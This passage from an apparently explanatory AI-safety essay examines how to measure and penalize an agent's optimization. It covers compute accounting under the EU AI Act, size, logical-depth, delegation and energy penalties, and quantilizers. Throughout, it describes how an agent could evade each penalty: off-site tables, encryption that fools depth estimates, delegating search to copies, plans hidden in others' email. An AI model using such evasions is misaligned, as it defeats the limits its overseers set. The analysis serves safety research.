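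As a general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer merges the weights of several models, the computation used to train each one counts. So does the computation used to produce model-generated (synthetic) training data that isn't public, including data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100, so the rule covers this kind of search, whose results end up in the weights.

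Many kinds of computation are exempt. Providers need not count the computation used to generate public synthetic data, to train a reward model (which scores outputs), or to do research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it. In distillation, where a model learns to imitate a parent model, they can also leave out the parent's training.

These exceptions can change the total enormously. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The parent then writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 20 billion parameters. The developer either keeps the first version of each passage or has the parent write ten versions and keeps the best. Using the standard estimates of six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token written, and ignoring the cost of picking the best versions, the totals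 for the small model are:

| Training text for the small model | All computation | Computation that counts |
|---|---|---|
| First version, kept private | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Best of ten, kept private | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Best of ten, published | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²³ |

Only the second model exceeds the threshold. By publishing the text, the developer reduces the official total by a factor of more than 80 without changing the model. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, so a provider may not know that it needs to count it.

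The AI Act has some protection against such gaps. The parent in this example would itself exceed the threshold if the developer put it on the market, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risks on other grounds. But the Act's explanation of the total refers to work done before deployment, so the rule does not obviously cover tables and plans that an agent later works out and stores outside its weights. A developer just above the threshold could also train the model less and let it search longer in use, which is the reverse of displacement.

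Even the computation that counts is hard to check. Providers' estimates can be off by 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. A study for the Commission's research centre, in the series *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, whether or not developers declare them.

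### Charging for stored size

A penalty on the amount of data an agent stores would not require a record of how the agent got the data. The penalty would be large for big lookup tables, such as the seven-piece chess tables, which take up 18.4 terabytes. But a successor policy can be much smaller. At two bytes per parameter, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues takes up about half a gigabyte, roughly 1/34,000 the size of the tables, and it can play from any position, though imperfectly.

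A plan with 20 steps and 1,000 possible actions at each step takes about 200 bits to store, even if it is the best of all 10⁶⁰ such plans. The three numbers that make the Miller–Rabin primality test reliable up to about 4.7 billion take 11 bits. A size penalty would therefore hardly affect a short result that took a lot of computation to find. Bernstein and Lange found a similar problem with measuring an attack by its program's length plus its running time.

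The size of a stored result limits how much selection it can hold, because b bits can single out at most one of 2ᵇ options. In principle, a designer could cap storage to keep an agent from storing an extreme choice. But if the agent can regenerate the list of strategies in the same order, it needs only 20 bits to record which of a million strategies scored best. A cap low enough to prevent that would also prevent the agent from storing a ten-digit phone number, which takes about 33 bits.

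A size penalty also has to cover data the agent can access but doesn't store. Otherwise, the agent could keep its table on someone else's server, just as chess players can look up endings on Lichess without storing them. A size penalty by itself could also make decision-time search more common, since Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on a model's length to favor models that search. A designer would therefore have to combine the size penalty with an effort penalty.

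### Logical depth

In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a way to infer from an object itself how much computation it took to produce. He treated the shortest program that produces an object as the most plausible explanation of its origin. The object's logical depth is roughly the time this program takes to run.

An object is deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to produce from that description. A string of a million ones is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because they have no pattern, so the shortest program contains the whole list and just prints it.

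The exact definition allows for programs slightly longer than the shortest one. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. Anyone who claims the object arose faster has to make s bits of arbitrary assumptions.

For example, a short program with the rules of chess can produce the seven-piece chess tables, but this takes months on large machines. A program that contains the finished tables can print them much faster, but it is about 18.4 terabytes longer. If no program in between does much better, the tables are deep, with a significance of about 147 trillion bits.

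Bennett's slow growth law states that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. If an agent starts with shallow data and has a deep table a minute later, it almost certainly got the table from somewhere else. Logical depth would therefore count the earlier computation even if nobody had logged it, no matter whether the agent, its training process or a stranger had done it. The same applies to a successor policy whose weights can only come from a long training run on simple data.

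Depth works poorly for short plans, however. A program that contains a 200-bit plan and prints it immediately is only slightly longer than 200 bits, so nobody can compress that program by much more than 200 bits. The plan's significance can therefore never be much above 200 bits, even if finding the plan took a thousand years. For the 11 bits of the Miller–Rabin numbers, depth is almost meaningless because it depends mostly on which programming language the definition uses.

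Depth also measures all computation, not just search for a high score. A long weather simulation can produce a deep result without comparing any actions. *Measuring Complexity* notes that living things are deep because of their evolutionary history, so an agent that stored a cow's DNA sequence would incur a large penalty for learning a fact about cows.

The same article compares a cow with a California condor. The two are about equally deep, but a billion cows share most of their DNA, so one cow contains far fewer unique deep bits than one condor. Logical depth does not solve the problem of reuse, because if a million agents use copies of the same table, a designer still has to choose between penalizing each agent in full and dividing the penalty among them.

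Nobody can compute depth in general. *Logical depth*, a page of research notes, points out that this would require knowing the shortest program for the object, which no method can always find. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may never stop running, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop and print the object.

In practice, a designer would have to use an ordinary compression program to estimate depth, and an agent could distort the estimate by encrypting its table. An encrypted table looks random, so the program would rate it as shallow. Its true depth would hardly change, because a short program could still generate the table and then encrypt it with the agent's key.

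*Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) defines two versions of depth that replace unlimited programs with weaker ones. One uses machines with a fixed amount of memory, and the other uses programs with a limited running time. Both obey a slow growth law and treat trivial and random sequences as shallow. But the results are about infinite sequences, so they do not directly provide a penalty for a particular table.

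### Charging for delegated optimization

Arbital suggests judging an agent partly by the optimizers it creates. Building a second, equally mild AI could count as a mild solution. Even if an optimizer arises only as a side effect of the agent's work, its optimization should count against the agent. This approach would cover a successor policy that searches for its own actions. It would not clearly cover a lookup table or a stored plan, since neither optimizes anything itself, so a designer would still need to count the search that produced them.

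Checking each successor separately is also not enough, because an agent can still pick the best answer from 100 equally mild copies of itself. One remedy is a single search budget that the agent must share with its copies and any systems they create. If the designer allows ten tickets' worth of search at Kinniment's slot machine and the agent starts five copies, each copy can buy two tickets, provided the agent buys none.

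To enforce such a budget, a designer must be able to recognize optimization in other systems. This again requires defining a subagent and separating delegated work from ordinary human thinking, both of which are difficult. The designer could instead let the agent use only programs whose search they have already measured. This is easier to enforce, but it rules out most existing software, and the agent may still find ways to delegate without a program, such as offering a prize.

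### Charging for energy

Every computation uses physical resources, so a designer could penalize energy use instead of trying to identify computation. Kinniment mentions energy as one of several general measures that would penalize thinking to some extent. A designer could also penalize the use of negentropy, the order that a system loses as it approaches thermal equilibrium. This penalty would cover any irreversible process, whether or not it involves a computer.

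A table, a successor policy and a stored plan would each incur a penalty for the energy used to make them if the measurement covered all the machines involved. Reuse would still reduce the penalty per decision. The penalty would also depend on the hardware, since a chip that does twice as much work per joule halves the penalty for the same search.

A more serious problem is that most useful actions use far more energy than thinking about them. An electric van needs roughly 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilometer. An AI chip that draws 700 watts could run for about 20 minutes on that energy and perform around 10¹⁸ operations. If an energy penalty covered both driving and computation, a delivery agent would gain from 20 minutes of intense search whenever it expected the search to shorten a route by more than a kilometer. The penalty would reduce driving but could also make the agent optimize harder.

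Penalizing only the energy that computers use would prevent this trade, but someone would have to identify the computers, including those of any company the agent hires. If the designer measures energy use everywhere, the agent's share is the total minus what people would have used without the agent. The designer therefore has to estimate a baseline, as with an impact penalty.

### Removing the means of storage

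A designer can also leave the penalty as it is and take away what the agent needs to avoid it. An agent without lasting memory has nowhere to keep a table or plan between decisions. If it also isn't allowed to train models, it can't train a successor policy. If the operators replace it after one decision, it has no later decisions to prepare for.

These limits don't prevent evasion through training, because 1,000 agents that each make one decision still share the results stored in the same weights. Each agent can also delegate a search within its single decision.

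If a penalty is flawed, using a new agent for each decision keeps one escape from making the next more likely, as long as the agent that escaped leaves nothing behind that later agents can use. It doesn't change the chance that at least one agent escapes, which was about 63 percent over 1,000 decisions in the earlier example.

Taylor and colleagues consider a safety measure unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system's failure to think of a particular strategy. A list of forbidden programs has this flaw, because a more capable agent may find one that isn't on the list. Hardware that cannot store data between decisions does better, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaving a plan in someone else's email. These limits also make an agent less useful. An assistant without memory, for example, has to ask for its owner's preferences every time.

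### Limiting the outcome with quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent's choices can depart from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as what a careful person would do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents this design by MIRI research fellow Jessica Taylor as a safer alternative to maximizers. A maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market would not take into account whether it accidentally caused a crash.

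To choose an action, a quantilizer ranks the actions in the trusted distribution by their score. It keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, then picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities. Because the remaining probabilities must again add up to 1, each one rises by a factor of 1/q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If harm is never negative, it follows that

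expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

The earlier delivery example, with 999 honest plans and one fake delivery, shows how much depends on that distribution. In the middle columns of the next table, the trusted distribution gives all 1,000 plans equal probability. In the last two columns, it comes from the records of couriers who fake one delivery in 100,000 and otherwise choose equally among the honest plans.

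| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a fake, equal choice | Average real value, equal choice | Chance of a fake, couriers' records | Average real value, couriers' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.001% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.93 | 0.01% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −1 | 1% | 0.98 |

The bound doesn't depend on when the search took place, because it constrains only the probability of each final action. If the agent draws at random from the top tenth of plans, the chance of a fake delivery is the same whether the agent ranks the plans after a request arrives or someone ranked them a year earlier and stored that tenth in a table. The same holds for a successor policy that reproduces these probabilities exactly. If someone draws one plan in advance and the agent uses it for 100 deliveries, the expected harm is also the same, but a bad draw repeats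 its harm 100 times.

In Kinniment's model, an effort penalty makes the agent act like a quantilizer only because drawing each ticket incurs the penalty, so the effect disappears when someone else draws the tickets in advance. A true quantilizer keeps its limit even if computation is not penalized.

The limit also applies to delegation. If the people behind the trusted distribution would start an unrestricted optimizer once in 10 billion decisions, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent does so at most once in 100 million. Arbital describes the design as a response to an adversary that can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but can lower the expected value of doing nothing only by a limited amount. The adversary can therefore ruin outcomes that would be very unlikely if the agent did nothing. This gives the agent a reason to avoid steering the future too narrowly, so it is less willing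 than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximizer.

The same bound restricts unusually good actions. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent chooses it at most once in 10 million. According to Arbital, a quantilizer will probably also fall short in the long run if good outcomes are very unlikely without its intervention. The protection can also be too weak, because a small chance of catastrophe multiplied by 1/q may still be unacceptable.

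Long tasks make this worse if the agent quantilizes each step separately, because the factors can multiply. With q at 10 percent, ten steps could make a harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as likely. To keep the total factor at 10 over 20 steps, the agent could raise any action's probability by only about 12 percent per step. Quantilizing whole plans avoids the multiplication but requires a trusted distribution over them.

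*When to use quantilization* examines the guarantee's other assumptions. The standard theorems give the best lower bound on performance if the values the designer left out of the score can only make an action worse. A related assumption is that the people who supply the examples may forget to mention some failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. If they often make a harmful mistake and the score rewards it, quantilizing makes the mistake more common.

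Optimization can cause the same problem if it has already shaped the trusted distribution. In the earlier example, a model that perfectly matched best-of-100 sampling returned the bad response about 9.5 percent of the time. If a designer used this model as the trusted distribution and kept the top 10 percent, the quantilizer would return the bad response about 95 percent of the time. The bound would still hold, but only relative to a model that was already unsafe. The designer therefore needs to know how much selection went into the trusted distribution before relying on it.
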